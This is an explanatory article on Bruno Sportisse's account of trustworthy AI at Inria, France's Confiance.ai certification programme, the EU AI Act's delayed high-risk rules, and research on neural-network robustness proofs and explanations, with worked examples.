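# Bruno Sportisse on trustworthy AI and Inria's research agenda

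## Inria and what Sportisse has meant by trustworthy AI since 2021

Bruno Sportisse, a French applied mathematician, became chairman and chief executive of Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, in June 2018. Trustworthy AI, in French *IA de confiance*, is the policy term for AI whose behaviour people can check and guarantee well enough to rely on it. The term appears in the French state's AI strategy, in the research programmes it funds, and in Inria's contract with the government. Sportisse has also used it in public, but has rarely discussed it at length. His fullest known account is a little over two hundred words long and was given in answer to a deputy's question in March 2021. He added to it in an interview the following month and in his remarks on digital sovereignty, where he gives most of his reasons.

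Inria dates from the Plan Calcul, the state's effort in the 1960s to give France its own computing capacity. It answers to the ministries of research and industry, and does its research in small project-teams. Sportisse told parliament in 2021 that each team has fifteen to twenty people and one roadmap, and works for four years before evaluators judge the results. Inria then had 220 teams, nine in ten of them shared with universities, which employed nearly 3,500 people. Since January 2024, Inria has also run a national programme agency that coordinates digital research well beyond its own teams. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported a €13.5 million programme on evaluating AI, which is part of the agency's work.

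The state sets Inria's objectives in a multi-year contract. The research minister, Frédérique Vidal, and the junior minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, signed the 2019–2023 contract in February 2020. Its preamble describes Inria as a tool of the nation's sovereignty and digital strategic autonomy, which Sportisse remarked was no trivial position to take in the academic world. He summarized the contract as concentrating resources on a few strategic subjects, including cybersecurity, quantum computing and a trustworthy AI "au bénéfice de notre industrie" (for the benefit of French industry).

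Sportisse has spent his whole scientific career at Inria or close to it. According to Inria Chile's online biography, *Bruno Sportisse*, he wrote his thesis on high-dimensional dynamical systems under a former head of the institute. In 2003 he and Isabelle Herlin founded a project-team on data assimilation, the technique of correcting a running simulation with fresh measurements. According to the engineers' association IESF (2019), he directed Inria's technology transfer from 2008 to 2012 and then advised ministers on digital policy. He worked for the medical device firm Thuasne from 2014 and for an AI start-up, Skopai, from 2016. A presidential decree appointed him head of Inria on 27 June 2018, and that October he also became president of a European research grouping, as ERCIM News reported in *Bruno Sportisse appointed CEO of Inria and President of ERCIM EEIG*. He signed the institute's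 annual report as its head in June 2025. The unofficial site france2030.pages.dev still listed him in March 2026, but that is weak evidence, and it is unconfirmed whether he holds the post in December 2026.

A few basic terms recur in discussions of trustworthy AI. Robustness means that a system's output stays correct when its input changes slightly or conditions shift. Explainability is the degree to which people can get a usable account of why a system produced an output. Privacy here means people's control over who collects and uses data about them, including what a trained model might reveal. Sportisse built his account on a fourth term, certification, which is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or process meets a stated standard.

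### The answer to Philippe Latombe

On 18 March 2021 Sportisse appeared before a fact-finding mission of the lower house of parliament on digital sovereignty. The deputy Philippe Latombe chaired the session and asked most of the questions. The mission had already held several hearings on health data, and Latombe asked whether France needed a system for validating medical algorithms like the one it has for medicines. He also asked whether the matter was already urgent and whether it required a law, and added that the same questions might in time apply to AI in general.

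Sportisse replied to that last remark that the question came down to what trustworthy AI covers. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition ouverte à la presse, de M. Bruno Sportisse* (2021) records his definition as "des algorithmes certifiés, prouvés, validés" (certified, proved, validated algorithms) within data processing chains. Because algorithms learn from the available data and change as the data change, he argued for certifying the entire chain, including all the exchanges and adjustments between data and algorithm.

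He did not define the three adjectives, which mean quite different things. Proving an algorithm means showing mathematically that it meets a specification. Validating it means checking on real cases that it does what its users need, and certifying it also requires an authorised body to vouch for the result. Engineers can prove things about a train's braking logic because they can write down exactly what it must do, but nobody can write down, in a form a proof could use, what a tumour looks like on a scan. For a diagnostic model that has learned from examples, a proof can therefore cover only narrower properties, such as that its diagnosis will not change when the pixels change by less than a set amount. That property is a form of robustness, a term Sportisse did not use.

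His point about the chain explains why the comparison with medicines is limited. In an invented example, a hospital uses a model that reads chest scans and flags signs of a lung disease. In January an outside body tests it on scans from 1,000 patients known to have the disease. The model flags 94% of them, and the body certifies it. With a medicine, the trial results would remain largely valid, because the molecule sold in December is the one that was tested, as long as the factory makes it properly. But this hospital retrains its model every few months on new patients. By June the model's internal parameters have changed, so the January certificate applies to a version the hospital no longer uses. The scans have changed too, because the hospital has bought a new scanner and begun to take patients from a neighbouring town.

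A second test in June would not fully repair this, because by then the model has influenced the data: the radiologists see its output before they make their own diagnosis. If another 1,000 patients have the disease and the model again misses 60, the radiologists might catch 30 of those and miss the other 30. The hospital's records would then show 970 sick patients, of whom the model found 940, so its detection rate would appear to have risen to almost 97% even though the model is no better than before. Worse, 30 scans of diseased lungs would go into the next round of training with the label "healthy". An inspector who looked only at the algorithm would miss the error, because it arises elsewhere in the chain, in how the hospital labels its scans.

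Sportisse was right about where to look, but it is harder to settle what a certificate for such a chain would guarantee. A certifier could freeze the model, making it a fixed product again, though it would become outdated as patients and equipment change. The certifier could examine each new version, but few hospitals would want to pay for that every quarter. Or it could certify the procedure for making changes: which data may enter, who labels them, and what tests a new version must pass before it replaces the old one. This seems closest to what he described, yet it gives patients a weaker assurance than a drug licence does, since a sound procedure can still produce a bad version. He did not say which option he had in mind or how often the certificate would need renewal.

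For Sportisse, trustworthy AI also includes a set of tools, the possibility of relying on trusted third parties to guarantee results, standards, and a framework set by legislators. He warned Latombe that digital technology is malleable and changes fast, so rules that are too rigid could stop innovation before it starts. Regulation is needed for transparency, he said, but it must not smother innovation, because the digital world depends on innovation as much as on trust.

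The two parts of this answer are in tension. Certifying the whole chain requires rules for collecting data, labelling them, retraining and testing, and any of these rules can turn out too rigid. Sportisse saw the problem, since he called it the whole difficulty that digital technology poses, but he did not say how to strike the balance. He also did not return to whether medical algorithms need their own law, beyond including the legislator's framework in the general idea.

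Sportisse gave this warning a month before the European Commission published its proposal for the EU AI Act in April 2021, so it could not have been a criticism of the Act, which sets duties according to a system's use and risk. The warning also came twenty months before ChatGPT. His picture of a chain fits a model trained for one task, on data that somebody could in principle list, better than it fits the general-purpose models that followed.

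### Trust and control

Earlier in the hearing, Latombe had asked what he called the mission's ritual question, how Sportisse would define digital sovereignty. Sportisse defined it as the capacity to control the framework in which digital society develops, the values that underlie it and the technical standards that govern it. He used the verb *maîtriser* in both its senses, mastering a skill and having something under control.

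His examples show how the definition relates to trust. In private life, sovereignty means knowing who controls personal data. Europe has a law for this, the General Data Protection Regulation, but he said that a law is not enough because somebody has to make sure it applies, and that takes technology. He gave this as the purpose of Inria's partnership with the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. He therefore treated privacy as a question of control over data and the technical means to enforce a rule, rather than as one property on a checklist for AI systems.

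For Sportisse, sovereignty in health meant deciding who defines the algorithms, and at what point an algorithm that assists a doctor takes over part of the doctor's work. He called this an eminently political question that should be settled after a debate. The hospital's certificate could establish that its model finds 94% of cases, but not whether the hospital should let the model report a scan that no radiologist has looked at. But he insisted that the country must master the technologies to answer the question well, and that French and European companies must take part if sovereignty is to be more than talk.

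He applied the same reasoning to software. Developers build AI systems with toolkits, which are large free libraries of ready-made code. He pointed out that Facebook played a key role in PyTorch and Google in TensorFlow, two of the main toolkits, while France had scikit-learn, which Inria had developed. All three are open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code, but Sportisse argued that whoever controls a toolkit also controls the training courses, companies and pool of skilled people that develop around it, and the direction they take. He did not fully spell out what this means for certification. If the entire chain has to be certified, the certifier must also assess a great deal of code that the hospital and its supplier did not write.

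Trustworthy AI came up once more near the end of the hearing, when Latombe asked why France had failed to win its neighbours over to its Covid contact-tracing app. Sportisse responded by talking about the need for shared European technology roadmaps. He said that anyone who wants to go beyond slightly hollow announcements about trustworthy AI has to remember that it depends on technological foundations and on chains of data processing coupled with algorithms "maîtrisés de bout en bout" (under control from end to end). He added that standards would have to govern these technologies.

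In the reply on medical algorithms the chain had to be certified, but here it has to be under control, which is a different demand. Certification concerns whether a system works, regardless of who made it, while control concerns who made it and who can change or withdraw it. A diagnostic model from California might therefore pass all of a French hospital's tests when one from Grenoble fails them. Sportisse moved between the two ideas without justifying the step, and a sceptic could say that the word "trustworthy" makes an industrial policy sound like a safety standard. The contract's phrase about the benefit of French industry does not dispel that suspicion.

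His remarks on data protection and health suggest a better case for joining the two. An authority that wants to check a chain needs access to the data and the code, people who understand them, and enough leverage to make the supplier correct faults. A country with no experts or industry of its own would have to take the supplier's word. On this view, a country needs some degree of control to verify anything, but it is far from needing to build everything at home. The French programme Confiance.ai, which brought manufacturers and researchers together from 2021 to 2024 to work on the engineering of trustworthy AI for critical systems, joined safety and industry in a similar way.

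### Public understanding, and algorithms that monitor algorithms

Sportisse told the deputies that technological sovereignty can only rest on agreement among politicians and citizens. He was drawing on Inria's recent and difficult experience leading the project behind the contact-tracing app StopCovid, later TousAntiCovid, which France built without the components that Apple and Google offered. He observed that public adoption of such a tool is decisive. In April 2021 he took the argument further in an interview with the government's advisory council on digital affairs, the Conseil national du numérique, published as *Reprendre en main notre destin numérique*.

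There he described people's relation to digital services as a kind of voluntary servitude, intrusive but very convenient. To escape it, in his view, people need to understand what is going on and have a real choice of tools. They do not all need to become AI specialists, he said, but without some idea of what an algorithm is, it is hard to grasp what is at stake in "what is called" trustworthy AI, which has very concrete consequences in health, companies and public administration. He also rejected the idea of technologists explaining matters to the ignorant, and wanted places where technologists and the public could learn from each other.

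In the interview, but not at the hearing, Sportisse said that helping regulators deal with online platforms that break consumer or competition law requires algorithms that monitor algorithms. Inria was building a technical platform for this purpose, Regalia, with the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. A certificate is usually issued before a system goes into service, whereas a monitoring algorithm checks what the system does afterwards and may not need the owner's cooperation. In the invented hospital, a program that compared the model's verdicts with later biopsies could have revealed the 30 missed patients, which the certificate could not. Someone would also have to vouch for the monitoring program, a problem Sportisse did not raise.

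He also wanted the results explained to citizens, so that they would learn what happens when they buy a train ticket or book a hotel room on a platform, or when an algorithm sets an employee's working hours. This is the nearest he came to explainability, but he was describing explanations that public bodies give about the systems they inspect. He did not ask for systems that can explain each of their own outputs, which is what researchers commonly mean by the word. Neither "robustness" nor "explainability" occurs in the hearing or the interview, and it would be wrong to credit him with the familiar list of pillars that other French documents use.

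### Statements since 2021

His later statements on the subject are scarce. In March 2024 Inria and two other public research bodies, the CEA and the CNRS, launched a national AI research programme with €73 million over six years. In the joint announcement, CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024), Sportisse called mastering the development of AI a critical issue of sovereignty, affecting everything from economic competitiveness to the proper working of society. He said it required considering research, training and innovation together. He did not mention trust, though François Jacq, the head of the CEA, did in the same announcement. In describing the programme, the three institutions list robustness, confidentiality and security as the scientific problems of trustworthy AI, and promise methods for evaluating systems against regulatory requirements. Their description does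 not show how much Sportisse had to do with the list.

His foreword to Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) also omits the term. It describes Inria's main mission as contributing to the nation's digital sovereignty, presents the new contract with the state for 2024–2028, and ends with the hope that digital technology will be part of the solution to political, democratic, economic and climate crises. He wrote that society must keep control (again *maîtrise*) of the possibilities that research opens up, within the framework of its values.

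The Paris AI summit of February 2025, which fell between those two texts, was an obvious occasion for a longer statement. The programme entry, ENS-PSL's *Bruno Sportisse*, lists him as speaking on 11 February in a session on a Franco-Chilean AI centre and on building AI in the public interest through international cooperation, but gives only the title. In the 2024 announcement and the 2025 foreword, he does not mention generative AI, the AI Act or the risk of human extinction from AI. Both texts are short and ceremonial, so they are poor evidence of what he thinks about these topics. They do suggest that when he has only a paragraph for AI, he uses it to discuss sovereignty.

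## The French grand challenge on certified AI and the Confiance.ai programme, 2021 to 2026

The French state was already paying engineers to work out how to certify algorithms when Sportisse told deputies in March 2021 that trustworthy AI meant certified, proved and validated algorithms. In July 2018 a new government body, the Innovation Council, had set two "grand challenges" in AI, state programmes that each address one technological obstacle. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by the national audit office, describes both. One aimed to improve medical diagnosis with AI. It funded 17 projects with mixed results, and the auditors do not mention any role for Inria in it. The other aimed to secure, certify and make reliable the systems that use AI. A separate grand challenge deals with resistance to cyber-attacks.

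PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* describes three pillars of the challenge on certification. Confiance.ai covers design, meaning how to build robust AI systems and get them into industrial products. PRISSMA, a research platform on the safety of self-driving vehicles, covers evaluation. AFNOR, the French standards body, coordinated the third pillar, standards, largely by bringing companies onto the European and international committees that write them.

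Julien Chiaroni, who directed the challenge from the state's investment secretariat, explained why it needed all three in an article for the Annales des Mines' *Faire confiance au temps du numérique* (2021). A manufacturer that documents how it built a system can offer part of the proof in advance, which reduces the number of tests a certifier has to run. Some tests are still necessary, and no test track can supply enough situations for a self-driving car, so Chiaroni wanted more simulation. He acknowledged that somebody must first show that the simulator is accurate, for instance by comparing its results with real trials. Neither the documents nor the tests are conclusive until a standard defines what result is good enough.

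Chiaroni also insisted that certifiers look at the whole system, including the data, the algorithm, the electronics and the conditions of use. This closely resembles the chain Sportisse described to parliament in the same month. The idea was probably common among the people running French AI policy, and there is no sign that it began with Sportisse. Chiaroni was more cautious than Sportisse about how far this approach would lead. His title refers to progress towards trust, "voire la certification" (or even certification).

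### Confiance.ai and Inria's place in it

Confiance.ai began in January 2021 with a budget of €45 million over four years, according to its first progress report, *“Confiance.ai” programme* (2021). SystemX, a technological research institute near Paris, led it. SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists thirteen founding members. Nine are companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four are Inria, the CEA, SystemX and a sister institute in Toulouse, IRT Saint Exupéry. The electricity company EDF appears as a partner in the programme's first call to laboratories, *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt* (2020), but not in the 2024 list.

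The call put public funding for the entire grand challenge at €30 million, to which companies and institutes would add their own money. Even if Confiance.ai had received all the public funding, it would have needed other sources for a third of its budget. The partners in this industrial programme set aside up to 20% of the budget for academic contributions.

Inria was a founding member of Confiance.ai but did not lead it. Juliette Mattioli of Thales chaired the steering committee, and Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide chaired the executive committee. KAIROS, an Inria project-team, was among eleven laboratories that joined through the call, and Inria researchers helped build at least one of the programme's tools. The announcements of 2021 and 2024 quote Mattioli, Mangeant and several state officials, but not Sportisse or anyone else from Inria.

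### The obstacles and the method

One of the programme's cases, a Renault system, illustrates the scientific obstacles listed in the call. The system used a camera and a trained model to judge the welds on a vehicle frame.

Much of the list concerns data. A sound weld, like a tumour on a scan, is hard to define in writing, so a collection of labelled images has to serve as the specification. The partners wanted methods for writing such specifications, measures of how well the images cover the "operational domain" (the range of conditions the system will operate in), and ways to detect when the data in service drift away from the training data.

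Other obstacles concern the component. The partners sought theoretical guarantees of robustness for neural networks, and components that detect when they are operating outside the conditions they were designed for. They asked how to qualify a system built on a network that someone else had trained, and how to ensure that a model behaves the same after engineers fit it onto a small on-board chip. The last group of obstacles concerns explaining models to people. A certifier and a factory operator need different explanations of the same model, and the call also covers how to measure the quality of an explanation.

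On 7 March 2024 the founding members opened an "end-to-end" method and a catalogue of open-source software to outside users. The catalogue covers engineering, data, evaluation, deployment and operation, with separate sets of tools for robustness, explainability and uncertainty. The Cour des comptes counted more than a hundred components, at various levels of maturity. A team applying such a method to the weld inspector would first list the lighting, steels and types of fault the system must handle, and check that its images cover them. It would then alter the images to see whether the verdicts change, examine which parts of the images influenced the model, and install a monitor to raise an alarm when conditions change.

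The reported trials vary in what they prove. Renault already knew that its automated weld inspector could work, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where a person checked the welds, especially the critical ones. The partners assessed the system's robustness, explainability and monitoring in what IRT SystemX describes as the first complete run of the method. The problem suited the method because the managers doubted the evidence more than the technology. SystemX does not report whether the managers changed their minds.

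The clearest result comes from Air Liquide, which uses cameras to count gas bottles in outdoor yards. Its model was trained mostly on sunny days and miscounted at night and in the rain. The team kept the model and cleaned its input images, removing raindrops and snowflakes and turning night images into day ones. According to a later brochure from IRT SystemX, this halved the night-time error, brought accuracy above 98%, and went into Air Liquide's production system. The gain is real, but the image-cleaning step is itself a learned model that could in principle add or remove a bottle, so a certifier would have to examine it too. Counting bottles is also hardly a critical task, though it is the best-documented success of a programme on critical systems.

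### TADkit

The clearest example of Inria's contribution is TADkit, a tool for finding anomalies in time series, such as successive pressure readings from a machine. SystemX developed it with Inria, the CEA, Air Liquide, Thales and IRT Saint Exupéry. It includes more than ten detection methods, which draw on deep neural networks, topological data analysis and uncertainty quantification.

An invented example shows why one method is not enough. The pressure in a healthy compressor swings between 4 and 6 bar every ten seconds. A simple alarm set to that range would catch a jump to 9 bar, but it would miss a valve that sticks and holds the pressure at 5 bar, which is a normal reading. To catch the stuck valve, a detector has to check how the pressure changes over time.

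A neural network can do this by learning to compress and rebuild stretches of healthy signal. A new stretch that it rebuilds badly probably differs from anything it has learned. Topological data analysis looks at the shape of the data. When engineers plot each reading against the one from two and a half seconds earlier, the healthy swing traces a closed loop, which shrinks to a point when the valve sticks. Uncertainty quantification can put a range around the next predicted reading, so that a value outside it counts as unexpected. These methods will often give different results, and TADkit lets engineers configure them, compare them on the same data and combine them.

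IRT SystemX reports that the partners applied TADkit's components to cases from Air Liquide and Naval Group, and that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* accepted a paper on the tool. It places TADkit at technology readiness level 3, which on the usual nine-point scale means an experimental proof of concept.

Even a good detector can be hard to certify. Suppose the compressor's detector judges one stretch of signal a minute and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. It will raise about 430 false alarms a month. If the machine has one real fault in that time, the operators will have stopped listening before it comes. They can make the detector less sensitive, but then it will miss more faults, and the miss rate is hard to measure because faults are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of faults, a tester would need to see it catch about 300 in a row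 (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). At one fault a month, that takes 25 years. Engineers can simulate faults instead, but that again raises Chiaroni's question of who vouches for the simulator.

### The AI Act and its moving dates

The AI Act made the engineering problem a legal one as well. It places its heaviest duties, short of outright bans, on "high-risk" uses. Some of these are stand-alone systems; the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The rest are AI components in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

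Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most stand-alone uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. For a medical device, the independent body that already examines the device will usually examine the AI too.

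The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure, and European standards committees are to supply the detail in harmonised standards. Once the EU has published these in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them gains what Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes as a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it has met the corresponding duties unless someone shows otherwise. A provider that does not follow the standards has to show compliance itself. Confiance.ai's method will therefore carry legal weight only to the extent that the standards include it or allow the evidence it produces. SystemX sits on several of the committees, presumably for that reason.

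Those standards were still to come in July 2026, when the EU postponed the high-risk requirements. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, due on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time, since the excessive demands on high-risk systems remain. This criticism is in line with Sportisse's warning about rules that smother innovation. But the delay also makes the other side of his argument harder to test, because in December 2026 no provider yet has to meet the high-risk requirements, and nobody can say how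 well any method prepares a company for them.

The Act also affects many of Confiance.ai's members less directly than one might expect. It excludes military systems, and for aircraft, cars and trains it applies mainly through each sector's own safety rules, which lawmakers are to adapt with the Act's requirements in mind. Airbus and Safran, for example, will therefore have to convince the aviation authorities first.

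### Certifying a product, a process or an organisation

"Certified AI" can refer to a certified product, process or organisation. A product certificate for the weld inspector would state that one version of it catches a given share of the faults in a given set of test welds. A process certificate would state that the supplier follows fixed steps whenever it builds or changes a model. An organisational certificate would state that the company has responsible staff, records and internal audits in place, but the company could hold it even if its weld inspector performed poorly.

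Product certification promises the most assurance, but its use for ordinary software shows its drawbacks. In the Annales des Mines, Renaud Labelle and Sylvain Leroy describe how the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies security products. A laboratory attacks the product, and one of the agency's certifiers checks that it has tried every possible line of attack. The results are solid, but the process soon becomes prohibitively expensive for complex products. After almost any change to the product, even a fix for a flaw, the laboratory has to repeat most of the work. Manufacturers therefore have little incentive to fix certified products, and customers can find certified products on sale with known weaknesses while uncertified ones are up to date. This would be a much bigger problem for an AI model that its owner retrains every few months than it is for a smart card.

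Labelle and Leroy see part of the remedy in the EU's new cybersecurity certification, under which a corrected version of a product can regain its certificate quickly if the maker's procedure for issuing corrections has passed an audit. The AI Act similarly requires a quality management system from the provider as well as evidence about the system itself. A system that keeps learning needs no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial one. This rule is the closest the law comes to addressing the case of the hospital that keeps retraining its model, but it helps only if someone can say in advance how the model will change.

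### After the programme

The programme ended in September 2024, according to the trade publication ActuIA. At the Paris AI summit the following February, the French government's *France 2030* (2025) announced a successor, the European Trustworthy AI Foundation, with partners from Germany, Greece, Norway, Britain, Canada and the United States. SystemX, one of its founders, now calls it the European Trustworthy AI Association. The association maintains the method and tools, and plans to contribute to a European scheme for evaluating and labelling AI systems and organisations.

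Confiance.ai had worked mostly on models trained for one task. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) announced a four-year project, CSIA, to extend the method to generative AI and to hybrid AI, which couples learned models with physical equations or logical rules. Its roughly ten test cases include a chatbot that answers questions about past flights and a system that proposes routes for ships. Inria is not among the nine partners, though the consortium remains open to others. SystemX said the EU's rules for high-risk AI would start on 2 August 2027, but the EU postponed that date by a year within weeks of the announcement. The project should finish around the middle of 2030, nearly two years after the last of these rules take effect.

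In November 2025 the Cour des comptes found that France had made real progress on trustworthy AI, citing the European testing facilities in which France takes part and a French-led project that prepares for checks under the AI Act. But it found that the grand challenges had lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that the state had kept patchy records of their spending and results. It is therefore hard to say with much confidence what Confiance.ai's €45 million bought beyond the catalogue.

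Another of the auditors' findings supports the programme's premise. In a separate scheme that helped companies and administrations try out AI, the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because its robustness had not been rigorously evaluated. Renault's hesitant quality managers seem to have been typical. The auditors also cite a survey in which 64% of French respondents had negative feelings about AI, against 54% in Germany and 50% in Italy, and in which 59% feared for their jobs. Certifying that an AI system inspects welds reliably would do little to ease that fear.

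There is little public evidence of certification, the goal named in the grand challenge's title. SystemX calls the method "proven" and "validated through industrial use cases", but its 2024 announcement, later brochure and 2026 release name no system that an authorised body has certified using the method. The Cour des comptes names none either. Some may exist, since companies do not always publicise certifications. Certifiers also had little to certify against because harmonised standards were lacking. A French-German label with VDE, a German technology association, was planned in 2022, and SystemX still described it as a plan two years later.

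The trials show that engineers in several industries could use the tools and that some of their systems improved. But testing whether the tools' evidence would satisfy a sceptical outsider requires an independent body to accept or reject a real critical system based on that evidence. Under the amended Act, no such body has to assess the AI in a regulated product against the high-risk requirements before August 2028.

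## Inria's research on robustness, explanation and privacy since 2021

Certifiers can ask only for evidence that researchers know how to produce. In France, Inria's own teams do some of the research on such evidence, and Inria coordinates much of the rest. In Inria's interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), two of its AI managers recall that the state asked Inria in 2018 to coordinate the research part of the national AI strategy. That role now includes coordinating nine AI clusters, which are university-led centres of research and training. Inria also co-leads the national AI research programme, PEPR IA, with the CEA and the CNRS.

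In its annual report for 2024, Inria puts state support for the clusters at €360 million and lists nine programmes in its programme agency, plus two that cut across all fields. These roles let Inria shape the national agenda but not dictate it, because universities run the clusters and two other research bodies co-lead PEPR IA.

Inria's work on trust is spread over many teams. In *AI@INRIA*, Schoenauer and Lefèvre (2022) counted 58 project-teams working directly on AI. They listed explainability, transparency, fairness, robustness, verification and certification under "all the aspects of trust". For example, Magnet, a team in Lille, works on fairness. Two of its researchers wrote FairGrad, an open-source program that measures and reduces a model's bias during training.

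### Proving that a network is robust

When Sportisse asked for "proved" algorithms in 2021, engineers could already prove properties of some conventional critical software, but seldom of neural networks. SAIF, a PEPR IA project that began in November 2023, aims to make such proofs possible for neural networks. Caterina Urban of Antique, an Inria team in Paris, coordinates it with Zakaria Chihani of the CEA. SAIF's opening presentation, *Safe AI through Formal Methods* (2023), lists seven member teams, three of them at Inria, and describes the difficulties. A trained model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and engineers can rarely split it into parts that each have their own specification. They often cannot write a specification at all, for example of what a tumour or a sound weld looks like.

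One of the project's main techniques is abstract interpretation, which analyses a whole region of possible inputs at once instead of testing them one at a time. The analyst describes the region by a simple shape, such as a range for each input, and calculates what the network does to that shape. Where the exact result is too complicated, the analyst replaces it with a larger, simpler shape that contains it. As Chihani explains in *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, any property that holds for the larger shape also holds for every output the model can produce from those inputs.

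A toy neural network for inspecting welds takes two measurements, x1 and x2, and accepts a weld if its output y is positive. It has two neurons, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and its output is y = h1 − h2. One weld measures x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, so y = 0.5. But the factory's lighting can shift each measurement by up to 0.1, so the engineers need to know whether the network would accept the weld for every x1 between 0.6 and 0.8 and every x2 between 0.1 and 0.3.

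Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of abstract interpretation, follows the ranges through the network. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h1. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.1. The output, h1 − h2, is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and at most 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, so the inspector accepts this weld however the lighting varies within those limits. The calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

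The true minimum of y is 0.3, reached at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.3. The calculated bound is sound, because no true value lies outside it, but it is loose. If the factory required y to stay above 0.25, interval arithmetic could not prove that y meets the requirement, even though it does. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. h1 reaches its minimum only when x1 is 0.6, and h2 reaches its maximum only when x1 is 0.8, so the two cannot happen together.

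Tighter methods keep track of such links. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main ones. CROWN bounds each neuron between straight lines that depend on the original inputs. For the weld inspector, this raises the lower bound from 0.2 to 0.25, just short of the factory's requirement. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If x1 + x2 is at most 1, h2 is zero and y equals x1 − x2, which is at least 0.3. If the sum is greater than 1, y simplifies to 1 − 2 × x2, which is at least 0.4. The true minimum is therefore 0.3, and the proof succeeds.

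With splitting, each neuron whose state is undecided can double the number of cases, so twenty such neurons can produce a million. Without splitting, the bounds get looser with each layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for part of the calculation on a six-layer network, the final bounds moved by 750 units or more. Memory also limits the standard tools, which have to fit the network and their own calculations on one graphics processor.

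### The size of network that proofs can reach

Under favourable conditions, these methods now work on image classifiers with millions of parameters. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), which SAIF partly funded, applied them to a network with 17 million parameters and 230,000 activations (units like h1 and h2). The conditions were favourable because the network's designers had trained it specifically for provable robustness and the images were only about 30 pixels a side.

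In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results of an annual competition. The winning tool, from a group of mostly American universities, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082 others. The networks entered ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, though the tools could not necessarily solve the problems for all of them. The transformers entered were mostly small versions of the type of network behind today's language models. One set of vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters because its designers had cut the layers to make verification feasible, and these models classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

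The French entry, the CEA's PyRAT, uses abstract interpretation. It came third in 2025 and again in 2026, when thirteen tools competed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report the 2026 result in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* and still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about ten thousand times as many as the network that De Palma and colleagues analysed. Language models are also harder to verify because their possible inputs are all the texts that somebody might type, whereas an engineer can give a range for a pixel's brightness. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10 to the power of 47 inputs that are ten fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a verifier which can only query the model has no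 practical way to prove a property of all such inputs, and that proofs will need input sets with more structure. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a property at the scale of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, but only for a specially constructed stand-in, and the property concerns only when to close a quotation mark.

Even a successful proof does not show that the verdict is correct. The proof about the weld shows only that small shifts do not change the verdict, so if the inspector was wrong about that weld to begin with, it will still be wrong after a small shift. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round numbers. The 2025 organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, and a year later they had to tighten their rules for judging such cases. A certifier would therefore want to know which hardware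 the proof assumes and whether anyone has checked the verifier itself.

Robustness proofs work best for small networks with a few physical inputs. One of the competition's oldest problems concerns networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, and engineers can specify in advance what they should advise in a given situation.

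### Explanations and what they leave out

A feature attribution, a common way of explaining a single output, scores each input for its influence on the result. For the hospital's lung model, the scores would form a coloured map over the scan. The radiologist has some reason to take the result seriously if the colour lies over a shadow in the lung, but if it lies over the label that the scanner printed in the corner, the model has probably learned to recognise the scanner.

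Such maps can be useful, but they may not reflect what the model computed. In the weld inspector, for example, a weld with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3 gives h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0.1 and y = 0.4. A gradient method, which measures how y responds to a very small change in each input, gives x1 a score of zero, because a small rise in x1 increases both neurons' outputs equally and their effects on y cancel. It gives x2 a score of −2. An operator would conclude that x1 played no part.

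Yet if the factory accepted only welds with y above 0.35, lowering x1 from 0.8 to 0.6 would bring y down to 0.3 and change the decision from accept to reject. Another common method sets each input to zero in turn and records the change in y. It gives x1 a score of +0.4 and x2 a score of −0.4. Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things, and an operator who sees only a coloured map cannot tell which it shows. In a network with millions of parameters, nobody can check this by hand as one can here.

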